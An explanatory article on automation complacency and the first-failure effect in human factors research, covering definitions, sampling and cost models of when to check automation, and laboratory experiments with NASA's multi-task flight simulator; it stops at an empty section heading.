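# Automation complacency and the first-failure effect: why people miss the rare errors of reliable machines

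## What automation complacency and the first-failure effect are

Automation complacency occurs when a person checks an automatic system less than some standard requires, and so misses its failures or notices them late. The first-failure effect is the narrower idea that people do worse at the first failure they meet than at later ones. Both ideas belong to human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the early work was on pilots. Researchers have since studied the same questions in industrial plants, partly self-driving cars and AI systems that give advice.

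### One operator and four gauges

Suppose an operator in a flight simulator is steering by hand, which needs her attention nearly all the time. Software monitors the four engine gauges beside her flight display. When a pointer drifts out of its normal range, the software lights a warning and corrects the fault. It does this correctly ninety-nine times. The hundredth time, it does nothing, and the operator doesn't notice the pointer even though it stays out of range, in plain view, for thirty seconds.

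This case illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. *Reliability* is the share of cases in which the automation does its job correctly, here 99%. The hundredth case is an *automation failure*, which means that the automation misses something, gives a wrong output or stops working. The gauges are the *raw information*, which is whatever a person could use to check the automation independently. The operator failed to act because the automation gave no alert, which is an *omission error*. If the routine had reported trouble in the left engine while the gauges showed it in the right, and she had shut down the left, she would have made a *commission error*, which is acting on automated advice that is wrong. The *detection rate* is the share of automation failures that people notice in time. If twenty operators fly the same session and eight of them spot the pointer, the detection rate is 40%.

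A falling detection rate is compatible with a safer system, which is easy to forget. The share of all cases in which the automation fails and nobody notices, the *undetected failure rate*, is a product:

undetected failure rate = (1 − reliability) × (1 − detection rate)

If an automated routine is right 90% of the time and its operators catch 80% of its failures, they miss 20 failures in every 1,000 cases. If the routine's reliability rises to 99% and the operators' detection rate falls to 30%, they miss only 7. Even operators who caught no failures would miss only 10 at that reliability. So a low detection rate doesn't by itself show that the automation made things worse. It may still show a loss compared with what was attainable, because operators who kept catching 80% of the more reliable routine's failures would have missed only 2.

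### Three claims under one name

People who discuss complacency often combine three claims: people check reliable automation less, they therefore miss its rare failures, and they miss the first failure more often than later ones. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

People check less when they look at the gauges less often or open fewer displays. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since every glance at the gauges takes some of the operator's attention away from flying, and the best rate of checking may be low for a very reliable routine. Checking less also doesn't have to lead to misses. If a gauge's pointer stayed in the red for five minutes, an operator who looked once a minute would catch it as surely as one who looked every five seconds.

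People can also miss things while checking as instructed. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that requiring operators to log readings is a classic way to keep them attentive, but that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An experimenter who finds a low detection rate therefore still has to show that too little checking caused it.

The first-failure effect is the tendency to miss an automated system's first failure more often than its later ones. Suppose thirty operators each meet four failures. If ten of them notice the first and twenty-five notice each of the others, there is a first-failure effect. If only ten notice each of the four, people are missing many failures, but there is no first-failure effect. An experiment in which the automation fails only once can't show whether there is an effect, however many people miss that failure,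 because there are no later failures to compare it with.

People don't reliably change their behaviour after a machine fails, even though they then know that it can fail and what a failure looks like. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research for the MITRE Corporation, describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students could hand over a simple task, telling letters from numbers, to an automatic aid. The share of students who used the aid did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the aid throughout the period in which it was failing. These results count against treating the first-failure effect as obvious, but they leave open whether it exists, because using an aid is different from neglecting to check it.

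### From a state of mind to a way of behaving

"Complacency" entered the field as a label for incident reports. NASA began collecting aviation incident reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, and *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) summarised the first three months. Complacency was one of the categories the system's coders used. Gawron quotes their definition as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

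That definition is hard to apply. Incident reports don't show whether a crew was self-satisfied, so a coder has to infer it, presumably from the crew's oversight, and then the label doesn't explain why the oversight happened. The word "unjustified" also presupposes that the crew's assumption was unreasonable. That should be an open question, judged by how the system had behaved until then. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher who worked on cockpit automation, called in 1981 for experiments to give the idea a firmer basis. The best-known of them appeared in 1993.

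*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments done by then and defined complacency by three features, no longer by a state of mind: a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and the shortfall has an observable effect on performance, usually a missed failure or a very late response.

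Complacency is hard to establish mainly because it has to be judged against a standard. An operator who checks the gauges at exactly the right rate will still miss an occasional fault that comes and goes while she is looking elsewhere, so a miss alone is not evidence of complacency. A researcher needs to know both how often she looked and how often she should have looked, and the second number is often missing.

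Requiring an observable effect also creates a slight problem. If two operators ignore their gauges equally but only one operator's automated routine fails, only that operator meets the definition. This is tolerable in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when the routine fails, but less so in a workplace, where neglect may go on for years before anything exposes it.

### Bias, trust and vigilance

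Automation bias, the concept closest to complacency, means using an automated aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. Complacency concerns how a person monitors a system, while automation bias concerns how a person reaches a decision with an aid's help. An operator who takes the absence of a warning as proof that the engines are fine commits an omission error that fits either description. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both, and found both in novices and experts.

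The difference is clearest in commission errors. Two operators might each shut down the wrong engine, one because she never looked at the gauges and the other because she saw that they contradicted the routine but trusted the routine more. Checking more often would have prevented only the first error.

Writers on AI policy tend to use "automation bias" for all of this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called *misuse* of automation, meaning overreliance that can result in failures of monitoring or in biased decisions. The broad term is fine for a general warning, but it causes problems when someone wants a remedy, because making people look is a separate task from making them believe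 what they see.

Trust is an attitude, while complacency is a way of behaving. The operator may trust the routine completely and still check the gauges because her instructions tell her to, or distrust it and not check them because flying takes all her attention. Researchers have blurred this distinction. Gawron quotes a 1997 paper by David Kaber and Mica Endsley that describes complacency as "human over-trust in computers". Indramani Singh and colleagues built a twenty-item questionnaire to measure a person's "complacency potential" using questions about attitudes, such as whether people save time by using cash machines rather than bank tellers.

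Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues tested whether the attitude predicts the behaviour in a 2001 experiment that Gawron describes. They gave the questionnaire to forty students, who then flew a task much like the one with the four gauges. The high scorers did worse at monitoring the automation, as expected if the questionnaire works, but they also did worse at the manual tracking task. If trust had led them to neglect the automated task in favour of the manual one, they should have tracked at least as well as everyone else. Scores on the questionnaire also correlated strongly (+0.71) with scores on another about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. A study of forty students, divided at the median, can't settle much, but the pattern fits ordinary absent-mindedness at least as well as misplaced trust in machines.

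The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. It occurs even without automation, for example in a person watching a radar screen for a faint blip. It results from time on the task, whereas complacency depends on how the machine has behaved and what else the person has to do. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the session length fixed and varying the machine's reliability. Without a control like this, when an operator misses a failure after an hour of faultless automation, either the automation's record or the hour of watching could explain the miss. Loose definitions also blur the distinction. Kaber and Endsley's description of the vigilance decrement, an operator's failure to observe changes and intervene when necessary, would cover nearly every missed automation failure.

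### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck and no experiment of her own. She argued that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him. The operator then gets the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, plus the job of making sure the automation is working.

Bainbridge thought that people could not do the job of monitoring an automatic system. By her account, vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So the plant needs automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Bainbridge held that operators will not monitor automatic systems effectively once these have run acceptably for a long time. This is the core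 of the complacency claim. She made it a decade before its best-known test and offered no study to support it.

Bainbridge described the operator's job as "very boring but very responsible". Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency under the opposite condition, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Boredom and overload may each produce missed failures, but they need different remedies. Having more to do might keep a bored operator alert, but it would make things worse for one who is already flying by hand.

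Bainbridge also argued that attention is not enough when a company installs a computer because it can consider more factors, more quickly, than a person can. The person then cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She considered making the signals more frequent, but warned against doing so by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

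### Stopped, silent or wrong

How hard a failure is to notice depends a good deal on the kind of failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that researchers have written so little about what counts as an automation failure that it is unclear which failures fairly test predictions about human performance. They argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad, and they use three aviation safety events to challenge narrow ones.

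Their alternative is a taxonomy, summarised in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024). Elementary failures are isolated breakdowns of a component. Systemic failures arise from the interplay of equipment, logic and functions that may each be working. A third category covers breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, and a separate one covers human and organisational slips. Cooke (2024), in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, would broaden the scope to place failures within a whole system of people and machines.

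These classifications describe how failures come about, but who notices a failure depends more on what reaches the operator. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that operators regard any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as a failure of the automation, whether or not an engineer would agree that the automation itself had failed. One broken sensor can also look like quite different failures to the operator. It might make the gauge routine switch itself off with a warning tone, leave the routine running silently while a pointer drifts, or make it report a fault in a healthy engine.

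When automation visibly stops, the operator knows it has failed and has to take over in time. When it fails silently, they will find the fault only if they look at the raw information. A wrong answer gives them something to act on, so they have to check the gauges and then trust them over the machine. Bainbridge had already noted that silent failures can be even harder to detect, because an automatic controller may "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. She wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

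Sometimes operators can't see the raw information they would need to check the automation. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated an approaching stall, and a faulty sensor reading set it off before two fatal crashes. Van Paassen and colleagues note that the pilots' instruments did not show that reading. They argue that a person who could see it would have noticed that it indicated a stall from the start of the flight, even though the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally, and would have concluded that the sensor was broken. It would be a mistake to call the crews complacent for not checking a reading they could not see.

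What a first-failure effect means also depends on the kind of failure. People may respond slowly or clumsily the first time automation visibly stops, but they can hardly overlook it, whereas they may never notice a first failure that gives no sign. Experiments that stage visible failures therefore measure surprise and skill at taking over, and poor performance in them is weak evidence that people had stopped checking the automation.

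## How often a reliable machine should be checked

In 2000, the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers who called people complacent had mostly not worked out how often those people should have checked the machine. A sensible person with several things to watch will rarely check a machine that almost never fails, and so will miss some of its failures. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

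In a 2003 paper, Moray called operators complacent if they check a machine less often than is optimal, sceptical if they check it more often, and "eutactic" if they check it at the optimal rate. There is more than one way to calculate the optimal rate.

### The standard from sampling theory

Moray and Inagaki took their standard from signal theory. A pointer's *bandwidth* is the highest frequency in its movement. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, an operator who wants to reconstruct the whole movement from separate glances has to look at a rate of at least twice that frequency. If the pointer's fastest swing back and forth takes ten seconds, its bandwidth is 0.1 hertz and she has to look at least every five seconds. An operator who looks that often is not complacent by this standard, no matter what she misses.

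John Senders had tested whether people look at gauges in this way in a study published in 1964, which Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) describe in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*. Five students watched four dials with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They did this for an hour a day, thirty days running, while a camera filmed their eyes. The number of glances per second at each dial rose almost exactly in line with its bandwidth:

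glance rate = 0.05 + 2.44 × bandwidth

The theorem calls for a slope of at least 2, so the students came close to it without having to know any signal theory.

In Senders's later experiments, with six dials and five high school students, the relationship was again nearly a straight line, but the slope was only about 0.6. The students looked at the slowest dial roughly three times as often as the theorem requires and at the fastest only half as often. The theorem requires the same total for both panels, 2.4 glances a second, but the fitted lines imply that people made about 3.1 a second with four dials and 1.8 with six. Senders suggested that people forget where a slow pointer was and have to look again, which leaves less time for the fast ones.

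Eisma and colleagues repeated Senders's six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and their results closely resembled his. People didn't look on a fixed schedule. The chance that someone would look at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed at that moment, which people may have noticed in their peripheral vision. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) had 33 students do the task with everything outside a small circle around their gaze blanked out in half the trials. Without peripheral vision, the students no longer distributed their attention effectively. So Senders's line probably depends partly on movement that people saw in their peripheral vision, and a failure that freezes a number on a screen gives no such cue.

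The sampling standard also doesn't quite match a supervisor's task, because it gives the glance rate needed to reconstruct a signal. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) conceded in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* that most real observers are instead "check-reading", or finding out whether a value is within its limits. The 1964 students were check-reading too. According to the report, their glance rates still fit the standard well because all four signals had the same power and the same size of significant deviation. Had these differed, the right glance rates would not have been proportional to bandwidth.

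A bigger problem for automation is that bandwidth describes how a pointer moves, not how often the software behind it fails. Two gauges can have the same bandwidth even if the software behind one fails once in a hundred cases and the software behind the other fails once in a million. The sampling theorem gives the same checking rate for both, which can't be right if checking takes any time or effort.

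### Looking has a price

Senders and colleagues calculated the share of an observer's time that a gauge takes as the number of glances it needs multiplied by the length of each glance:

share of time = 2 × bandwidth × time per glance

Checking a gauge with a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz takes 10% of an operator's time if each glance lasts half a second, so ten such gauges would take all of it. Each glance also takes longer when she needs a more precise reading, because a finer reading contains more information.

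They treated attention as a single channel, with the gauges queuing to be read. With only one gauge and no distractions, an observer would detect nearly every event. With two or more independent gauges, she will sometimes miss an event on one because she is reading another. This supports Moray's objection, since the misses come from the number of things to watch and even an ideal observer would make them.

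The 1966 report also describes a threshold for deciding when to look. For an observer who is check-reading, each look carries a penalty, and so does a value straying outside its limits. Together these penalties determine how probable trouble must be before she should look. Her uncertainty about a gauge grows after each look, so she returns to it when the probability of trouble has passed that threshold. Carbonell's model, which Eisma and colleagues summarise, extends this to a whole panel. Looking at one instrument postpones looking at the others, so the best strategy is to look next at the one with the highest risk, which depends on both the probability that the pointer will cross its limit and the penalty if it does.

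Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied a cost model to existing data from a simulated flight with one automated task. By this model's measure, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at a higher cost, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency would be expected to make them less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

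In their model, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This seems to conflict with the intuition that a more reliable machine needs less checking, and with the rule in the next few paragraphs. The optimum depends on what a modeller counts as a loss, so two researchers could watch the same operator and disagree about whether she was complacent. Researchers have since run experiments that compare operators' checking with a calculated standard, and their conclusions depend on whether that standard is right.

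### When a check is worth its cost

The simplest version of the problem has no clock in it. A machine produces an output, and a person either accepts it or checks it first. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the output is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *c* is the cost of checking.

If she accepts the output unchecked, her expected cost is p × L. If she checks, she pays c for certain and still suffers the loss when there is an error and the check misses it, so her expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

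check if p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $2, an uncaught error costs $200, and a check finds 80% of errors. Checking then saves money only if the machine's error rate is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or 1.25%. It is therefore worth checking a machine that is 98% reliable, but not one that is 99% reliable.

| Reliability | Cost per case with checking | Cost per case without checking | Cheaper choice | Undetected failure rate under that choice |
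|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.8 | 4.0 | Check | 0.4% |
| 99% | 2.4 | 2.0 | Don't check | 1.0% |

When the machine improves from 98% to 99% reliable, a rational user stops checking altogether. Her detection rate falls from 80% to zero, and the undetected failure rate rises from 0.4% to 1%. An observer who saw only the failures would conclude that the better machine had made her careless, though her expected loss has fallen from 2.8 to 2.0.

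The rate of undetected errors jumps fivefold when the machine's reliability passes 98.75%, because the operator stops checking. Just below that level, she checks everything and misses an error in 0.25% of all cases, while just above it she checks nothing and misses one in 1.25%. The machine would have to reach 99.75% reliability to bring the rate back down to 0.25%. So even if everyone behaves reasonably, a manufacturer who improves a product from 98% to 99.5% reliability could increase the number of errors that get through.

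Whether this is acceptable depends on who bears the losses. The whole saving in the example comes from the checks she no longer does, while losses from uncaught errors rise from 0.8 to 2.0 per case. If she saves the time and somebody else bears those losses, that person is worse off even though the average total is lower. Suppose she loses only 50 of the 200 from an uncaught error, and the rest falls on passengers or patients. Her own threshold for checking is then 5%, so she would rationally accept, unchecked, the output of a machine that was wrong 4% of the time. Moray's objection answers the charge that she is miscalculating, but it doesn't show that her checking rate is the one everyone else should want.

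The rule also doesn't account for the correct outputs that a person who checks will sometimes reject. If she rejects one correct output in a hundred, and each such mistake also costs 200, the benefit of checking the 98% reliable machine falls from 3.2 to about 1.2 per case. That is less than the 2 a check costs, so she shouldn't check that machine either.

A more useful refinement is to treat different kinds of case separately. Suppose the 99% reliable machine makes most of its errors on one recognisable kind of case. These cases make up a tenth of all cases, and the machine is wrong on 8% of them. By the rule, she should check these and leave the rest. This would cost 0.92 per case, less than half the cost of checking nothing, and would cut the undetected failure rate from 1% to 0.36%. A person who rarely checks may therefore do very well or very badly, depending on which cases she checks.

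### What a clean record proves

The rule requires a value for p, which users seldom have. They usually have only a run of cases in which nothing went wrong.

A standard way to estimate the error rate from such a run is to start with a *uniform prior*, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and update it after each case. After n flawless cases, the expected error rate is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which first falls below 1.25% after 79 cases. A user with the costs above who wants only to minimise her expected cost on the next case should stop checking at that point.

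A run of 79 flawless cases is far from showing that the machine is good enough. A machine with an error rate of exactly 1.25% would get through 79 cases without an error 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.25%, a checker needs about 239 flawless cases in a row, because a machine with that rate would produce a run that long less than 5% of the time. Two people may agree about the evidence but stop checking at different points, because one wants the best result on average and the other wants something closer to a guarantee.

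Both figures hold only if she would have known about any error. If her checks find only 80% of errors, "flawless" means only that she found none, and the figures rise to 99 and about 299 cases. The figures also depend on future cases resembling past ones. Two hundred flights in calm weather are little evidence of how an autopilot handles ice, and a software update may make the earlier record irrelevant.

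How often a user should check also depends on the prior. A uniform prior is very pessimistic about a commercial product, because it puts the expected error rate at 50% before the first case. A user with good reason to start from an expected rate of 1% wouldn't check at all. Two people can therefore watch the same machine perform flawlessly and reasonably differ in how much they check it, which is another reason it is hard to call one of them complacent.

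People sometimes rely on much shorter records than any of these. Aerossurance describes a near miss close to Doncaster in 2015, in which a team of railway workers walked back from a job while trains were still running. They had made the same walk earlier that day without incident and assumed it would be fine again. The team agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper the article discusses, would drop that word and ask whether people misjudged a risk or judged it correctly and accepted it. Under the checking rule, the workers may have had the wrong value for p, or a reasonable value but too little concern about L. Better information would help mainly in the first case.

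### Why a user who stops checking stops learning

The rule deals with one case at a time, so it leaves out a benefit of checking. A check can catch an error in the current case, and it also gives the user evidence about how often the machine is wrong. Once she stops checking, she gets no more of this evidence unless she learns of errors in some other way.

As a result, she is more likely to correct an underestimate of the machine's reliability than an overestimate. If she underestimates it, she keeps checking, finds few errors, and revises her view. If she overestimates it, she stops checking and, because the machine fails silently, doesn't notice her mistake. For example, she should check a machine that is 98% reliable, but about one user in five would see it handle 79 cases without an error and stop checking. Those users would then pay 4.0 per case instead of 2.8 for as long as they used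 it, believing that they were saving money.

It may also partly explain why, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review, simple practice does not overcome complacency. A person who isn't looking for a machine's errors doesn't get more evidence about them by spending more hours with it.

A user who thinks ahead should therefore check for longer than the rule suggests, and how much longer depends on how many cases remain. She might also keep checking a few cases at random. Checking one case in twenty costs only 0.1 per case in the example, but it reveals changes slowly. If the machine's reliability dropped to 95%, she would go through about 500 cases on average before finding an error, and the machine would have made about 25 errors by then.

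Ordinary learning of this kind can produce a first-failure effect without any lapse of attention. Suppose she stops checking after 79 clean cases, the 80th fails, and she learns of the failure from the damage. Her expected error rate rises from 1.2% to 2.4%, which is above the threshold, so she resumes checking and can catch the next failure. She would need another 79 clean cases before she stopped again. But if the first failure came after 1,000 clean cases, her estimate would rise to only 0.2% and she would still not check. So a rational user should show a first-failure effect after a short clean record, and little or none after a long one.

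### Why people might depart from the rule

If people followed the checking rule, they would check more whenever the loss from a missed error grew or a check took less time or effort, even if the machine's reliability stayed the same. They would also still find the same share of errors when they did check. Psychologists have described several mechanisms that would make people behave differently.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig and colleagues had some participants read a description of two gambles, including the odds, before choosing between them. Others learned about the gambles by drawing outcomes on a computer as often as they liked. People who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. Part of this difference arises because small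 samples often miss rare outcomes. If an outcome has a one-in-fifty chance of occurring on each draw, about two-thirds of people who draw twenty times will never see it.

Most users learn about a machine by using it, like the participants who sampled. If users also underweight rare failures, telling them the machine's failure rate in numbers should make them check more, even if the machine and the stakes stay the same. A user who happened to see an early failure should also check more than another user of the same machine who didn't. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants saw the result of every draw, whereas a user who doesn't check may not see the result. That would presumably make the underweighting worse.

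The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, even while actively looking for them. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to search cluttered pictures for particular objects, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed a larger share of the objects when few pictures contained one than when half of them did. One explanation is a shift in the response threshold, meaning that a person who almost always answers "nothing there", and is almost always right, comes to need stronger evidence before reporting an object. Unlike the vigilance decrement, the effect depends on how rare the targets are, not on how long the person has been searching.

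For someone who supervises a machine, this means that d, the chance that a check catches an error that is present, falls as errors become rarer. If d in the worked example fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold for checking would rise from 1.25% to 2%, and checking the 98% reliable machine would only break even. The low-prevalence account predicts that people will miss errors while looking straight at them and will also raise fewer false alarms. Underweighting of rare events would not by itself produce either result, since it concerns whether people check at all. The low-prevalence account also gives no strong reason to expect a first-failure effect. After one error in a thousand cases, errors are still very rare, so the second should be nearly as easy to miss as the first, unless the shock of the first changes how the person searches.

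Christopher Wickens's model of visual attention, SEEV, covers the opposite part of the problem, where people point their eyes. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA, writes the chance that a person will look at a given area as a sum:

chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

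Salience is how much an area stands out, and effort is how far the eyes have to travel to reach it. Expectancy is how often something happens there, which depends on Senders's bandwidth, and value is how much the task depends on that area. A gauge that reliable automation keeps in range has low expectancy. If it also sits at the edge of the panel and never flashes, it has low salience and takes more effort to look at.

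The checking rule multiplies the chance of an error by the loss, so a large enough loss justifies checking for a very unlikely error. SEEV adds its terms, so the other terms together can outweigh a high value. Wickens notes that people rarely look at a slow-changing display at the edge of their view, even when they value it.

SEEV is the only one of these accounts in which the panel's layout matters. Moving the neglected gauge to the centre should make people look at it more, even if the machine and the stakes stay the same. Eisma and colleagues found some evidence for the general idea in the six-dial replication, where people came closer to the sampling theorem when the fast dials were in the middle of the panel than at its outer edges. But SEEV models where people look, so it can't explain why someone looks at an error and still fails to see it. Eye-tracking can therefore help to separate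 SEEV from the low-prevalence effect by showing whether people who missed a failure had looked in the right place.

In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), Farrell and Lewandowsky proposed that complacency is learned. A connectionist model is a network of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with experience. Such a network learns the responses it most often meets in each situation, so a long spell in which software deals with every fault can train it to do nothing when a fault appears. The network does this out of habit, without estimating reliability or weighing pros and cons.

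The model reproduced the basic complacency effect and the effects of task complexity and varying automation reliability. It also reproduced the effect of periodically returning control to the operator, which a habit account and an account based on estimated risk predict differently. An operator who handles faults by hand for ten minutes learns nothing new about how often the automation fails, so her estimate of p should not change. If she nevertheless catches more failures afterwards, she has probably recovered a habit of responding. The same result could also fit SEEV if the manual period made her expect more to happen on that gauge.

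A habit should also return gradually, as she practises it. A sudden improvement after a single failure would suggest that she had changed her mind about the machine. The model's successes are encouraging but limited evidence, because Farrell and Lewandowsky set out to explain existing findings, and matching known results is easier than predicting new ones.

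## Laboratory experiments that vary how reliable the automation is

To learn whether people watch a machine less when it is more reliable, experimenters have to control how often it fails. Many have done this with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a program that NASA published in 1992 and researchers still use.

### Three tasks on one screen

The battery is a simple desktop flight simulator that gives one person three tasks at once. In the tracking task, a marker keeps drifting off its target and the person steers it back with a joystick, which takes almost constant attention. In the fuel task, she switches pumps on and off to keep the tanks near their target levels. This task needs some planning but can usually wait a few seconds. In the monitoring task, she watches a set of engine gauges. Each pointer normally wavers around the middle of its scale, and she presses a key when one goes out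 of range.

In the complacency experiments, people do the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitors the gauges. The routine detects most engine malfunctions, but the experimenter programs it to miss some, which the person is supposed to catch. Reliability here means the share of malfunctions that the routine detects. The routine gives no warning when it misses one, but the gauges show everything a person needs to notice the failure. If the person misses it too, the cause can't be missing information, whereas on the 737 MAX it could be.

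### The 1993 experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported two experiments in which 40 people flew the simulation for four half-hour sessions. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

The high reliability level was probably 87.5% and the low level 56.25%. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) gave these figures in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, which repeated the comparison with the gauges in a new position. The figures equal 14 and 9 out of 16, which suggests that each ten-minute block had sixteen malfunctions. If so, the more reliable routine missed two malfunctions per block and the less reliable one missed seven.

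People monitoring gauges with an automated routine caught 33% of its failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability alternated, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, regardless of the routine's reliability.

The last result shows that people didn't miss failures because they misunderstood the task or couldn't see the pointers. Boredom alone doesn't explain the misses either, since those with the least to do did best. That fits poorly with Bainbridge's picture of the bored supervisor, although half an hour in a laboratory is much less boring than a night shift in a control room. The vigilance decrement can't explain the gap between the constant and alternating groups, because both worked for the same length of time.

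A more serious possibility is that people miss failures because failures are rare. The alternating routine failed four or five times per block on average, while the constant high-reliability routine failed twice, so people using the alternating routine had more practice at spotting failures and more reason to expect them. But the constant low-reliability routine failed seven times per block, and people didn't catch a significantly larger share of its failures than of the high-reliability routine's. The groups were small, so a moderate difference between these two could have gone undetected, but that's less likely for a difference as large as the gap between 33% and 82%.

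The consistency of the routine therefore seems to have mattered more than its average quality. Parasuraman and Riley list consistency, along with reliability and workload, among the factors that affect how people monitor automation. One plausible reason is that the routine changed every ten minutes for the alternating group, so their latest impression of it kept going out of date. The constant groups had no reason to revise their first impressions.

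Moray's objection, that a sensible operator with other things to watch will miss some failures, would apply to the constant groups if the alternating group had monitored better but done worse at tracking or fuel management. Singh and colleagues looked for such a trade-off in their 1997 repeat and found no evidence of one. If people can catch many more failures without doing worse at their other tasks, then those who catch few are probably checking less than they should. This is the best evidence in these experiments for calling the behaviour complacent, but it comes from only twelve people, six in each group, and could easily have missed a small trade-off.

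It is also hard to argue that people were sensible to neglect monitoring the low-reliability automation, which left a malfunction uncorrected about every minute and a half. But missing a malfunction in a laboratory isn't dangerous, and people may have cared more about the tracking task, where they could always see their own errors.

### Whether more reliable automation gets less checking

The 1993 experiments didn't find a significant effect of how reliable the machine was, although they are famous as evidence that people neglect reliable machines. Other experiments have found one. In another 1993 study, May, Molloy and Parasuraman reported that people caught a smaller share of failures as reliability rose. Bagheri and Jamieson reported in 2004 that people with constant, highly reliable automation detected fewer failures. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 nonpilots with an automated routine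 of low, moderate or high reliability, and found more complacency when reliability was constantly high. Their study had three times as many participants as the 1993 experiments that found no significant effect, so it had a better chance of detecting a difference.

Experimenters can measure how much people check an aid by giving them a separate view of the raw information and recording how often they open it. This is more direct than counting missed failures. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments that did this, and separated two properties of an alarm. Its *positive predictive value* is the share of its alarms that are genuine, and its *negative predictive value* is the share of its silences that are correct. As either value rose, people more often went along with the aid without checking, and less often looked at the raw information.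 Checking fell more steeply for silences (a slope of −0.90) than for alarms (−0.52), though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The first of the three claims about complacency, that people check more reliable automation less, has fairly good evidence. But the checking rule predicts the same thing, so checking less does not by itself make someone complacent. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people tracked a target while an aid helped them look for threats in pictures. He calculated the best strategy and found that people's behaviour moved towards it with experience. In his later work on the same kind of task, participants accepted some loss of accuracy to give more attention to tracking.

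Feedback is the most likely reason that Schuler's participants learned to check sensibly when people in the gauge experiments apparently didn't. Schuler's participants found out after every trial whether the aid had been right, so they could adjust. A person who overlooks a pointer may never learn that the routine failed, and so has no reason to change her habits. If this is correct, Schuler's results apply to automation whose errors are soon discovered, and the gauge results apply to automation whose errors go unnoticed.

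Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, found a result that seems to contradict most of this. Each of 96 people supervised several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, while the researchers tracked their eyes. Participants detected failures roughly equally well at all three levels. They also divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment, whereas someone applying the checking rule would have looked most often at the least reliable one.

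This study conflicts less with the others than it seems to. In the others, different people used automation of different reliability. In this one, each person used all three levels together, and Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people by default trust such a set of displays as a single system. People may well check a reliable system less than an unreliable one without distinguishing the more and less reliable parts of the same system. If they check every display equally and catch the same share of failures on each, the 70% display will have six times as many undetected failures as the 95% one, because it fails six times as often.

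The type of failure mattered much more than the automation's reliability. People overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention, but after a miss the person has to find the problem unprompted. People also detected fewer failures when their workload was high, in line with the 1993 result that people did very well when monitoring was their only task.

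### When an aid is worse than none

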